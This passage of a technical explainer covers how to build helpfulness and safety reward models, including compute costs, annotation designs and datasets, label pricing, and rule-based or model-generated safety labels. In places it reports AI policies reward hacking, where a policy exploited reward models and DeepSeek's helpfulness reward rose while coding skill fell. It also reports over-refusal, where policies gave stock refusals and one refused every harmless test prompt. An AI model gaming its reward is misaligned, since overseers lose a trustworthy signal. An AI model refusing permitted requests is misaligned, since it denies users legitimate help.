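- k(M + L) for fully separate models
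- M + kL for a shared backbone with one head each
- M + kL + kA for a shared backbone with one head and one adapter each

In a typical 70B model, a simple linear head has 8,192 weights, one for each number in the backbone's final features. An adapter a thousandth the size of the backbone has about 70 million weights. With these sizes, a second reward model adds the following to the running example.

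| Second reward model | Extra memory for weights | Extra GPU-hours to score 500,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 70B model | 140 GB | 49 |
| Separate 8B model | 16 GB | 5.6 |
| Adapter and head on the first 70B model | 0.14 GB | 49 |
| Head on the first 70B model | 16 kilobytes | Almost 0 |

Adding a head to a reward model takes almost no extra compute because any number of heads can share one forward pass. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes ArmoRM's 19 scores as all coming from one final layer with a row for each score.

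Each adapter needs its own forward pass, at least from the first layer it changes. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses five adapters on one backbone and makes one forward pass over the prompt for each. During text generation, each adapter also needs its own cache of earlier tokens.

Software can run several adapters in parallel, but this doesn't remove the extra arithmetic. The example code in *Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) copies each batch for every adapter and passes all the copies through the frozen weights together. Reading the weights only once this way helps with generation, but arithmetic usually limits the speed of scoring, so the gain there would be small.

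A developer can save computation by putting adapters only in the upper layers. If the safety adapter changes the top 20 of 80 layers, both scores can use the same features from the lower 60, and the second score takes a quarter of a pass, or 12 GPU-hours instead of 49. The developer would have to test how much accuracy this loses.

An adapter can also be merged into the backbone, and *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes that it then adds no delay. However, merging loses the memory saving here because the changed backbone can no longer produce the original helpfulness score.

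Sharing a frozen backbone also reduces training compute. With an adapter, the backward pass still carries gradients through the frozen layers but doesn't compute gradients for their weights, which cuts the operations per weight and token from six to about four. Training only a head takes two, because the backbone runs only a forward pass. For all 220 million tokens in the running example, full training takes 64 GPU-hours, training an adapter takes 43, and training only a head takes 21.

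A frozen backbone always gives the same features for a given response, so the developer can store them and train new heads without running it again. The stored features for 220,000 responses take up only 3.6 GB. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) trains two small heads on a frozen reward model for up to 600 passes over the data, which would take far more compute if the backbone had to run on every pass.

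### Sharing with the policy

Reward models can also share weights with the other networks in the training loop. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used one 7B Llama model for all four roles in PPO. It had one head for predicting the next token and another for the reward. One adapter turned it into the policy and another into the critic. With both adapters off, it served as the reference model and the reward model.

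A version that also used adapters but kept four copies of the network needed 53 GB of memory for the models. Sharing the network cut this to 16 GB, so each GPU could process four samples at a time instead of one. The time per sample fell from 18.8 seconds to 6.5.

With the 7B model and GPT-4 as the judge, the shared version had an average win rate of 55.5%, against 50.7% for the version with four copies. With a 1.3B model, the shared version did worse, at 52.3% against 56.6%. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that the smaller network had too little capacity for both language and reward prediction. When they also used a single adapter for the policy and the critic, the 7B model's win rate dropped to 46.5%. Some pairs of tasks evidently need separate weights, although this experiment did not directly test whether helpfulness and safety do.

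The reference model already processes every finished response, so its features could also supply the reward heads. In the running example, this would remove the 49 GPU-hours for the first reward model as well as the second. This would work only if the reference model's features were good enough to predict rewards, and Santacroce and colleagues trained their model from the start to serve as both reference and reward model.

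### Evidence from ensembles

Much of the early evidence on shared reward models comes from ensembles, groups of reward models trained to predict the same preference. Combining their scores makes it harder for the policy to exploit one model's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues built ensembles of three reward models from a 7B model. They couldn't run PPO with three separate reward models because it required loading all of them, so they compared only the shared versions. The policy trained with the adapter ensemble had the highest win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses. When they generated up to 200 responses per prompt and picked the one with the highest score, adapters and separate models did about equally well.

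The lead for adapters may be small. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the adapter version scored 4.35 and the version with only separate heads scored 4.20, with margins of 0.12 and 0.10. Zhang and colleagues also report 4.16 for three separate models and say all these results came from PPO, which conflicts with their statement that they couldn't run it.

Their training recipe may be more useful than the ranking. They first trained the whole backbone with three heads on one set of comparisons, then froze it and trained the adapters on another. Training only the adapters worked poorly when the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. A developer who wants to score two qualities could similarly train the backbone on helpfulness comparisons, then add an adapter for safety.

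*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three separate 1.3B reward models with one 1.3B backbone that had three heads. Both versions used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. To measure reward hacking, a 6.7B model that was not used to train the policy scored the policy's responses. The two versions did about equally well, and both avoided the decline that occurred with a single reward model.

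The shared model needed one pass over the data, while the separate models needed three passes each. The shared model used a ninth of the training compute, measured by operation count. Ahmed and colleagues report large savings in memory and time but give no measurements of either.

These experiments show that sharing a backbone saves resources and can work well when every head has the same target. Helpfulness and safety are different targets that sometimes conflict, so a change to the backbone that improves one score could worsen the other. Ensembles that model a single preference can hardly reveal this problem.

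*Pragma-VL* reports that a policy trained with a single-head reward model learned to give stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests alike. A version with separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness balanced the two better. This is some evidence for keeping two scores, but it doesn't show that a shared backbone is as accurate as two separate models.

There is also evidence that small adapters on a shared model can differ in when they refuse. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues trained ten adapters on one frozen language model, using an objective that encourages specialisation, and measured how often each refused prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. On the hardest prompts, the variance in refusal rates between adapters was 0.118 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.054 when the objective didn't encourage specialisation. The variance barely changed on clearly toxic prompts.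 These adapters produced policies rather than reward models, and none was trained specifically to judge helpfulness or safety. Still, the result suggests that adapters sharing a frozen backbone need not all make the same compromise.

### Frozen backbones with small heads

Freezing the backbone removes the risk that safety training will damage the helpfulness score. But the new head can only use information already in the features, so it may be less accurate.

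Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, measured how much accuracy is lost by freezing the language model, though in a different field. They trained a reward model to judge questions from scientific peer review on three qualities: effort needed to answer, use of evidence and connection to the paper's content. Each quality had its own head on a frozen 20B language model. Average accuracy was 72%, compared with 73% when they also trained the language model. Training the heads took less than 30 minutes on one GPU, and the heads used 300 megabytes of memory.

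The design of the heads mattered more than freezing the backbone. Each head was a small transformer, the same type of network as the backbone, and read an average of the features from the last 50 tokens. Simpler heads with the same input reached only 65%. A developer who gets poor results from a linear head should therefore try a larger one before adding a second backbone.

The one-point gap may not carry over to safety. Sharma and colleagues had only 572 annotated questions, which is little data for training a backbone. Training it might help more with 10,000 safety comparisons. The three qualities they studied are also closer to one another than helpfulness is to safety.

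Small heads can also reduce the cost of updating the reward model regularly. Llama 2's developers found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the policy's responses change, so they collected new comparisons for each version of the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model during reinforcement learning, but changes only the head because the cost of updating the whole model would be "unacceptable". With two separate full-size reward models, the developer would have to update both in full.

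### One generative model with two questions

A generative reward model can judge both helpfulness and safety without extra weights, given different instructions for each. Yuan and colleagues did this to evaluate their policies, though not to train them. They prompted a reasoning model to grade each response as safe or unsafe, and separately to rate its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

Asking two questions about a response normally means processing the response twice. But if the input puts the prompt and response before the question, the model can process them once, store the intermediate results in a key-value cache, and reuse them for both questions. The table shows the calculated GPU-hours for a 70B model in the running example, leaving out the short instructions.

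| Length of each assessment | Response read twice | Response read once |
|---|---|---|
| One-word verdict | 97 | 49 |
| 100 tokens | 136 | 88 |
| 1,000 tokens | 486 | 438 |

Reusing the cache saves 49 GPU-hours for both one-word verdicts and long assessments. That is half the compute for one-word verdicts but only a tenth for long assessments, because reusing the cache doesn't speed up generating the text.

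The cache for the response can be reused only if the instruction comes after the response. The results stored for each token depend on everything before it, so a different instruction at the start makes the cache unusable. InternLM2's reward model, for example, gets its instruction in a system prompt at the start, so reusing the cache would require moving the instruction to the end and probably retraining the model on the new format. Separate adapters for the two questions would also prevent reuse, since each needs its own cache.

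When the instructions are long, putting them before the response can take less compute. Suppose the safety rules take up 2,000 tokens and the helpfulness instruction 100. If they come after the response, the model must process them again for every response, and reading takes 151 GPU-hours in total. If they come first, the model can cache them once for the whole run and read each response twice, which takes 97 GPU-hours. With two questions, putting the response first takes less compute only if the two instructions together are shorter than the response.

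A developer could also prompt the model for both scores in one assessment. The model then processes the input once and generates one text, but the scores are less independent because it generates the second with the first already in its context.

### Averaging weights

Another way to avoid a second pass is to average the weights of several reward models. Zhang and colleagues mention this as an alternative to averaging the models' predictions. It produces a single network that needs only as much memory and scoring compute as one model.

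Averaging the weights of reward models makes most sense when the models predict the same preference. Averaging a helpfulness model with a safety model produces one model with a single blended score. The developer could change the balance without new training by averaging again in different proportions, but a method such as Safe RLHF would no longer have a separate safety score to constrain. The models must also have the same architecture, which rules out averaging a 70B helpfulness model with an 8B safety model, and they usually need to start from the same checkpoint.

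Even then, the averaged network's score is generally not the average of the two original scores, because a neural network's output isn't linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two linear heads on the same backbone does give exactly the average score, but those heads already share a forward pass, so averaging them would save almost nothing.

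## Planning the human labels: one question or two

Every arrangement described so far needs human labels, and the number of reward models doesn't determine how to collect them. The developer also has to decide whether to gather separate prompts for safety and whether to ask annotators separate questions about the same responses.

A team can keep ordinary and harmful requests in separate sets and ask only one question about each pair of responses, or it can use a single set and ask two questions about every pair. Either kind of data can train one reward model or two. Anthropic, for example, collected two separate sets in 2022 and trained a single reward model on both.

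### Anthropic's two collections

Bai, Jones and colleagues describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) how Anthropic hired online workers to chat with its language models. At each turn the worker wrote a message and chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

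For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the safety data, they red-teamed the model by trying to provoke bad behaviour, such as advice on planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Workers relied on their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmful", and the researchers discarded comparisons where the worker had only the weakest preference.

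Choosing the more harmful response let workers exploit a weakness as fully as possible. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which describes Anthropic's red teaming in more detail, adds that seeing two responses at every turn gave workers twice as many chances to find a harmful one.

Choosing the more harmful response still gives a usable comparison. If response A is more harmful, the Bradley-Terry loss can treat B as the preferred one. But the conversation then continues from the worse response. After a few turns the model has already been helping with the robbery, and the data contain little about what a good response would look like at that point.

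Bai and colleagues later regretted this design. Earlier in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A flat refusal was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score, and refusing is easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and tried to talk the user out of it, but their data gave it almost nothing to learn this from beyond the first turn. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and advise other developers to have workers choose the better response.

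That advice is hard to follow. In early versions of the task, some workers were confused by having to provoke harmful responses and also pick the least harmful one, and they often mislabelled pairs as a result. A developer could have one group write the attacks and another label the responses, but then a second person has to read every conversation.

### Two questions about the same responses

Researchers at Peking University asked about both qualities on every pair. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, took most of their prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and kept only the opening question of each conversation. This avoids the problem with later turns, though the labels then cover only single exchanges. They generated several responses to each question with Alpaca-7B, and about 70 annotators labelled them in two stages:

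1. The annotator checks one response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm. The response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
2. The annotator sees several responses to the same prompt with their safety labels, and ranks them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response must come above every unsafe one.

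The two rankings often conflict by design. Annotators ignore law and morality when they rank helpfulness, so a detailed, workable plan for a crime ranks above a vague one.

Ranking also yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt. A ranking of k responses contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so three responses give 3 pairs and six give 15. The 10,000 safety comparisons in the running example would take 20,000 responses as separate pairs, but only about 4,000 if annotators ranked them in groups of six. However, those responses would cover 667 prompts instead of 10,000, and the overlapping pairs carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

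BeaverTails first had annotators judge safety and rank the responses in a single pass, but the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. They disagreed with the annotators about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. Moving the safety check into its own stage raised agreement in quality inspections by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

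*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) extends the scheme to 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. It also includes annotators' answers to a combined question about the same pairs, so the two approaches can be compared.

### How scarce safety labels are

| Collection | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
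| Anthropic, later models | 74,000 | 2,000 | 3% |
| BeaverTails | 362,000 | 362,000 | 50% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 167,000 | 167,000 | 50% |
| Running example | 100,000 | 10,000 | 9% |

Anthropic began with nearly equal numbers of helpfulness and safety comparisons, but for its later models it collected 37 helpfulness comparisons for every safety comparison. Its safety data were scarce overall because of how it divided that later effort. The first round shows that workers could supply much more.

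Hundreds of thousands of safety comparisons are now public, but they may not suit a particular project. The responses in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and a reward model trained on them may misjudge responses from a much stronger policy. The licences of both Peking University datasets forbid commercial use. The labels also follow the researchers' rules, under which a strong opinion on a political topic can count as unsafe. A developer with different rules would have to relabel such items.

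Useful safety pairs also become harder to find as the policy improves. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses on Dai and colleagues' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.45%. If the two responses in a pair are independent, getting 10,000 pairs with at least one harmful response takes about 13,000 pairs at the 53% rate and more than 200,000 at 2.45%. From the second round on, the researchers attacked the model themselves to find prompts that still drew harmful responses.

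### What higher agreement is worth

To test whether separate questions help, Dai and colleagues also asked annotators for a single overall preference on responses from the first round. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the combined question, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness, 66.53% for safety and the 50% expected from guessing.

A simple model turns these agreement rates into a value per label. Suppose each pair has one correct answer, and each annotator independently picks it with probability p, whichever response it is. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

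$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad 2a - 1 = (2p-1)^2$$

The annotator's edge over guessing is 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect annotator. The number of labels needed to reach a given level of certainty is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², so the signal in each label is proportional to 2a − 1.

| Question | Agreement | Implied accuracy p | Signal per label |
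|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, combined | 61.65% | 74% | 0.23 |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | 69.00% | 81% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF, safety | 66.53% | 79% | 0.33 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 62.39% | 75% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 60.91% | 73% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails, safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 90% | 0.63 |

On the Safe RLHF figures, one helpfulness label carries as much signal as about 1.6 combined labels, and one safety label as much as about 1.4. Asking both questions doubles the number of judgements and raises the total signal per pair from 0.23 to 0.71, which is about three times as much, or 1.5 times as much per judgement. Adding the two signals only makes sense for a developer who wants both scores, since the labels measure different things.

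The BeaverTails figures show no gain per judgement from asking two questions, although Ji and colleagues worked at the same university as the Safe RLHF team and used similar guidelines. Their two comparison questions together give 0.47 per pair, which is twice the signal of Safe RLHF's combined question for twice the judgements. The responses and annotators may have differed between the projects, and only Safe RLHF compared the two approaches directly, but a developer still can't count on the 1.5.

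Pointwise labels, which mark each response as safe or unsafe, look like better value than asking which of two responses is less harmful. Annotators in BeaverTails agreed much more often on the pointwise labels, and each one carries nearly three times the signal of a comparison. If one response is labeled safe and the other unsafe, the labels already show which is less harmful, so annotators only need to compare pairs in which both responses have the same label.

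All these numbers depend on the assumption that annotators make independent errors. Shared training and guidelines can lead them to make the same mistakes, which raises agreement without raising accuracy. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time, but the annotators had seen labels suggested by GPT-4, so this figure would be a poor basis for the calculation.

The model also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that annotators all agree on some pairs, because the answer is obvious, and guess at random on the rest. Then 2a − 1 is the share of obvious pairs: 23% for the combined question, 38% for helpfulness and 33% for safety. The same values of a fit either assumption. If all pairs are equally hard, a second opinion on the same pair helps to correct errors. But if some pairs are obvious and annotators guess on the rest, a second opinion adds nothing,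 and the developer should label new pairs instead.

A developer can test which description fits better by having ten people label each of a few hundred pairs. If the pairs were equally hard and accuracy were 81%, most votes would be near 8 to 2. With the mixture, many votes would be unanimous and most of the rest would be near 5 to 5.

Annotators weigh helpfulness and safety differently, so some of their disagreement on the combined question is not error. Separate questions keep this disagreement out of the labels. The developer must then choose the weights, but can do so openly and consistently.

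Asking about one quality at a time doesn't guarantee high agreement either. Anthropic's workers answered one question per pair, and they agreed with the researchers on about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues also had workers review each other's conversations, and those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A high agreement rate may therefore mean that the pairs were easy, so any test of one question against two should use the same pairs for both.

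### Policies trained on combined and separate labels

Higher agreement matters only if it leads to a better policy. PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji et al.) trained three versions of Alpaca on each kind of label and compared each trained model with the one it started from. The table gives win rates for helpfulness, then harmlessness.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, combined labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels |
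|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8%, 83.7% | 81.4%, 86.1% | 87.3%, 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 78.7%, 63.8% | 84.3%, 88.6% | 87.4%, 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9%, 77.1% | 82.5%, 86.8% | 87.8%, 92.5% |

In PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels did better than combined labels in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points. But the paper used ordinary RLHF to train the policies with combined labels and Safe RLHF to train those with separate labels, so Safe RLHF's changing multiplier λ could account for some or all of the gain.

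An earlier test in BeaverTails has the same weakness. As judged by GPT-4, the policy trained with Safe RLHF on separate labels beat Alpaca-7B on 86% of prompts for helpfulness and 83% for harmlessness. The policy trained with ordinary PPO on combined labels beat Alpaca-7B on 65% and 69%.

A developer could isolate the effect of the labels by training two reward models on the separate labels, adding their scores with fixed weights, and using the same reinforcement learning algorithm as for the combined labels. The comparison should also hold the labelling budget constant. Separate questions take at least two judgements per pair, so the combined question should be asked about more pairs for the same money.

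The number of questions may not be the most important choice. In the BeaverTails column, combined labels from PKU-SafeRLHF beat separate labels from BeaverTails on both helpfulness and safety for all three models. The newer dataset had more varied prompts, 32% less garbled text in its responses and more consistent labels. These experiments can't show which of the changes helped, but a developer with a fixed budget may gain more from better responses and closer inspection than from asking annotators a second question.

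A stronger reason to ask two questions is that the developer can combine separate labels later but can't recover them from a combined label. If one response is both more helpful and safer, the combined label prefers that response. If the two labels conflict, the developer can apply a rule, such as preferring the safer response unless both are safe, and can change that rule without going back to the annotators.

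### Work beyond the labels

Annotators need to learn what each question means and how to judge the two qualities separately. Dai and colleagues found in early consultations that workers could struggle to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as unrelated, so the researchers wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the rankings. They also tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time.

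Quality checks take a lot of skilled time. In BeaverTails, the labelling company's inspectors reviewed every annotated pair. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. The inspection team eventually became the main bottleneck, because each inspector had to talk to the researchers often. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the team used GPT-4 for a first inspection, then human inspectors checked 10% of the labels and researchers another 5 to 10%, so people repeated 15 to 20% of the work even when every batch passed.

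The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines let annotators set aside questions that require expert knowledge of fields such as finance, programming or physics. This makes helpfulness data somewhat less varied, but it could remove from safety data the technical requests on which a mistake would be most dangerous. The developer may therefore need to hire a chemist or a security engineer to label a small part of the set.

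Safety work also exposes people to disturbing text. Ganguli and colleagues consulted trust-and-safety professionals, warned workers about the content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Most workers seemed to enjoy the task, and the researchers found no sign of significant distress. But about 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so most of the exposure fell on a small group. Dai and colleagues' annotators had regular in-person meetings to help with stress.

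Safety rules change more often than ideas about what makes an answer useful, and each change can make old labels wrong. Labeling each category of harm separately reduces the amount of relabeling. If the rule on drugs becomes more lenient, annotators can recheck only the responses with a drugs label. If it becomes stricter, they also have to search the responses labeled safe for new violations. If a single label combines helpfulness and safety, the developer can't tell which preferences depended on the old rule and may have to relabel every pair about drugs.

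### Pricing the running example

Published pay rates vary widely. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues paid workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five red-teaming conversations, or about $0.38 to $0.48 per comparison at about four comparisons per conversation. They paid workers from another platform $20 an hour. Annotators in Beijing earned an estimated $7 to $9 an hour in 2023 and $8 to $9 in 2024, more than twice the local minimum wage.

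Labelling companies charge more because their prices also cover recruitment, management and inspection. Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected comparisons under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and also had annotators mark which responses were safe. In July 2023, the newsletter Interconnects estimated the market price of these comparisons. After correcting an error in the calculation, it gave two figures, about $25 million and over $8 million, or about $18 and $6 for each of the 1.4 million comparisons. Meta did not disclose either figure.

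The responses in the running example are long, so the lowest of these prices is unrealistic. Two 1,000-token responses contain about 1,500 words, which take just over six minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading alone costs about $0.80 per pair at $8 an hour and $2 at $20 an hour. Responses in Llama 2's data were only about a quarter as long, so even $6 may be too low for a company's price here.

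The table assumes that a second question about the same pair costs half as much as the first, because the annotator has already read the responses.

| Labelling plan | Judgements | At $0.80 | At $2 | At $6 | At $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question per pair | 110,000 | $88,000 | $220,000 | $660,000 | $1.98 million |
| Both questions on safety pairs only | 120,000 | $92,000 | $230,000 | $690,000 | $2.07 million |
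| Both questions on all pairs | 220,000 | $132,000 | $330,000 | $990,000 | $2.97 million |

Asking a combined question on every pair would cost the amount in the first row. Wages and vendor prices have probably changed since 2024, so a developer should get current quotes. The ratios between the rows don't depend on the price.

Asking about helpfulness on the 10,000 safety pairs adds less than 5% to the cost. This seems worth paying for because it gives the helpfulness model examples of useful and useless answers to harmful requests. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, for instance, needs a helpfulness score on such requests.

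Asking about safety on all 100,000 ordinary pairs would add another 45 percentage points, and annotators would mark both responses as safe in most of those pairs. Asking about a random sample of 2,000 would add less than 1 percentage point and still give the safety model some harmless conversations to learn from.

At $6 per comparison, redoing all the safety labels costs $60,000 each time, twice as much as adding the helpfulness question to the same pairs.

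## Replacing human safety labels with labels from models and rules

When the safety rules change, a language model can relabel the old responses under the new rules, so a developer doesn't have to pay people to do it. People still have to write the rules and check a sample of the labels, and most published methods also rely on human data collected earlier.

### From a written rule to a label

The labelling model, often called a judge, gets a rule, a prompt and a response, followed by a question with fixed answers. Suppose the question is whether the response gives instructions for a crime, and the judge's next-word probabilities are 0.76 for "yes" and 0.04 for "no". Dividing 0.76 by the sum of the two gives a 0.95 probability that the response breaks the rule. A cutoff at 0.5 turns this probability into a pointwise label.

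In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether a response contains an apology, than when they rate a response against the whole of a long policy. Their method, developed at OpenAI, splits the policy into true-or-false statements and gives each one a weight.

Under one example rule, the assistant should decline to help forge a prescription, briefly and without scolding the user. The table shows scores for three responses, using invented numbers. The weights are +2 for refusing, −2 for judgmental language and −4 for complying.

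| Response | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Rule score | Helpfulness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Forgery instructions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −3.8 | 2.5 | −1.3 |

The helpfulness model alone would favour the forgery instructions. Adding the rule score puts the brief refusal first and the instructions last.

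Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to synthetic responses whose correct ranking followed from the policy. For each pair, they minimised

$$\text{loss} = \max\big(0,\ 1 + R(\text{worse}) - R(\text{better})\big)$$

where R is the total. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1, as it does for every pair in the table. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

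OpenAI's method adds the rule score directly to the reward during reinforcement learning. A developer could instead turn the ranking into three comparisons and train a reward model on them. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) uses this approach. A rater scores each response in a pair from 0 to 1 on a selection of rules, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. Mu and colleagues avoided training a reward model this way because it might fail to learn some of the rules from the examples.

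### Constitutional AI: two sources of labels, one reward model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They showed a language model a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 written principles, and asked which response fitted the principle better. One principle favours what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons without human labels. People provided another 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

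Anthropic trained a single reward model on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, as it had with its earlier human labels, although a model now labeled the harmlessness set. Model labels also ended the shortage of safety data, since 57% of the comparisons were now about harmlessness. A language model also wrote 140,335 of the harmlessness prompts, and people wrote the other 42,496.

The labels were probabilities, which worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. If the judge gives response A a 0.8 probability of being better than response B, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. With a label of 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss, even in doubtful cases. Judges that reasoned step by step before answering gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited those probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which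 capped the target gap at about 0.4. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policies more harmless than policies trained on Anthropic's older human labels. However, for this test they were told to prefer responses that explained an objection over evasive ones, and the people who labelled the older data had no such instruction. Some of the gain may therefore come from a clearer definition of harmlessness. The test used 8,135 human harmlessness comparisons, nearly as many as the running example has for training.

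### DeepSeek-R1: two reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate reward models for its reasoning model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes.

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model data | 66,000 pairs of responses | 106,000 prompts with responses |
| Label | Which response is better | Safe or unsafe |
| Source of labels | DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model | Not given in the account of the data |
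| Loss | Pairwise | Pointwise |
| Text scored | Final answer only | Reasoning and final answer |
| Prompts in reinforcement learning | 66,000 | 12,000 |

DeepSeek-V3 judged each helpfulness pair four times, with the responses in random order because judges can favour a response because of its position. The researchers averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also made sure preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers.

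For reward modelling, the safety dataset had 60% more labels than the helpfulness dataset. The helpfulness model probably still processed more text, because its 66,000 labels each covered a pair of responses, or 132,000 responses in total. Safety data were scarce only among the prompts for reinforcement learning, where they made up 15% of the combined helpfulness and safety prompts. To judge whether safety data are scarce, a developer therefore needs to count labels and prompts separately.

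DeepSeek's researchers describe the safety responses as "annotated" under predefined guidelines, but in their account of the reward models and data they don't say whether people or a model did the annotation. The recipe is good evidence that a developer can build a large pointwise safety set, but it can't show that model labels can adequately replace human ones.

For each prompt, only one of the two models scored the responses. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It documents one case in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests.

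### Human labels that remain

Mu and colleagues compared rules with human safety labels. Annotators rated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, giving roughly 27,000 ratings. The rule-based method used the same prompts but needed only 518 human-labelled responses to tune the judge's instructions. Researchers then evaluated the trained policies without knowing which was which.

| Safety data added to helpfulness training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
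|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human ratings produced the safest policy, but the rules better balanced safety against over-refusal. The human-trained policy might still be the right choice for a product where any unsafe answer would do serious harm. Better data collection could also reduce its over-refusal. The first policy trained on the human data refused every harmless test prompt because the data had too few low-rated refusals of such prompts, and the researchers had to repair the dataset.

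The method needed a capable judge model. The largest judge answered 94% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while one trained with about 0.5% as much compute answered 75% correctly. Policies trained with smaller judges refused more harmless requests.

Later methods differ in how much human data they need, and "no new annotation" often means that someone else has already paid for it.

| Method | Human or existing labels still needed |
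|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | 135,296 helpfulness comparisons for training; 8,135 harmlessness comparisons for testing |
| Mu and colleagues | 518 labelled responses, plus human helpfulness comparisons |
| Jiang and colleagues | Conversations from existing safety datasets; 100 pairs of rules checked by hand |
| Li and colleagues | 12,000 human critiques and 48,000 pairs with existing preference labels |

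Jiang and colleagues checked pairs by hand and found that the rule meant to be stricter was stricter in 85% of them. Most of the 48,000 pairs that Li and colleagues used aren't about safety, but some come from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection.

*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows why existing labels are still useful when a model does the judging. The researchers trained general-purpose reward models that accept any written scoring guide, or rubric. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20,000 examples and explained each score, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% whose scores differed from the existing labels, leaving about 14,000. Without those labels, the mismatched examples would have gone into the training data unnoticed.

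### The price of a model label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that labelling a pair of summaries costs $0.06 with a model, which judged each pair in both orders, and $0.67 with a person. These estimates exclude the cost of setting up the model and training the annotators. The relative gap was wider in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, where human labels cost $0.083 each and GPT-5.2 labels cost about $0.001.

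The table applies several prices to the 10,000 safety comparisons in the running example. The last row assumes $2 per GPU-hour, the rental price DeepSeek used when calculating the cost of its own training.

| Labeller | Price per comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People, reading time only at $8 an hour | $0.80 | $8,000 |
| People, through a labelling company | $6 | $60,000 |
| Model, at the 2023 price | $0.06 | $600 |
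| Developer's own 70B model, judging each pair in both orders | $0.0008 | $8 |

The 2023 price is for short summaries, and the last row covers only a one-word verdict. But even if either price were ten times higher, model labels would still be cheaper than human labels at the labelling company's price.

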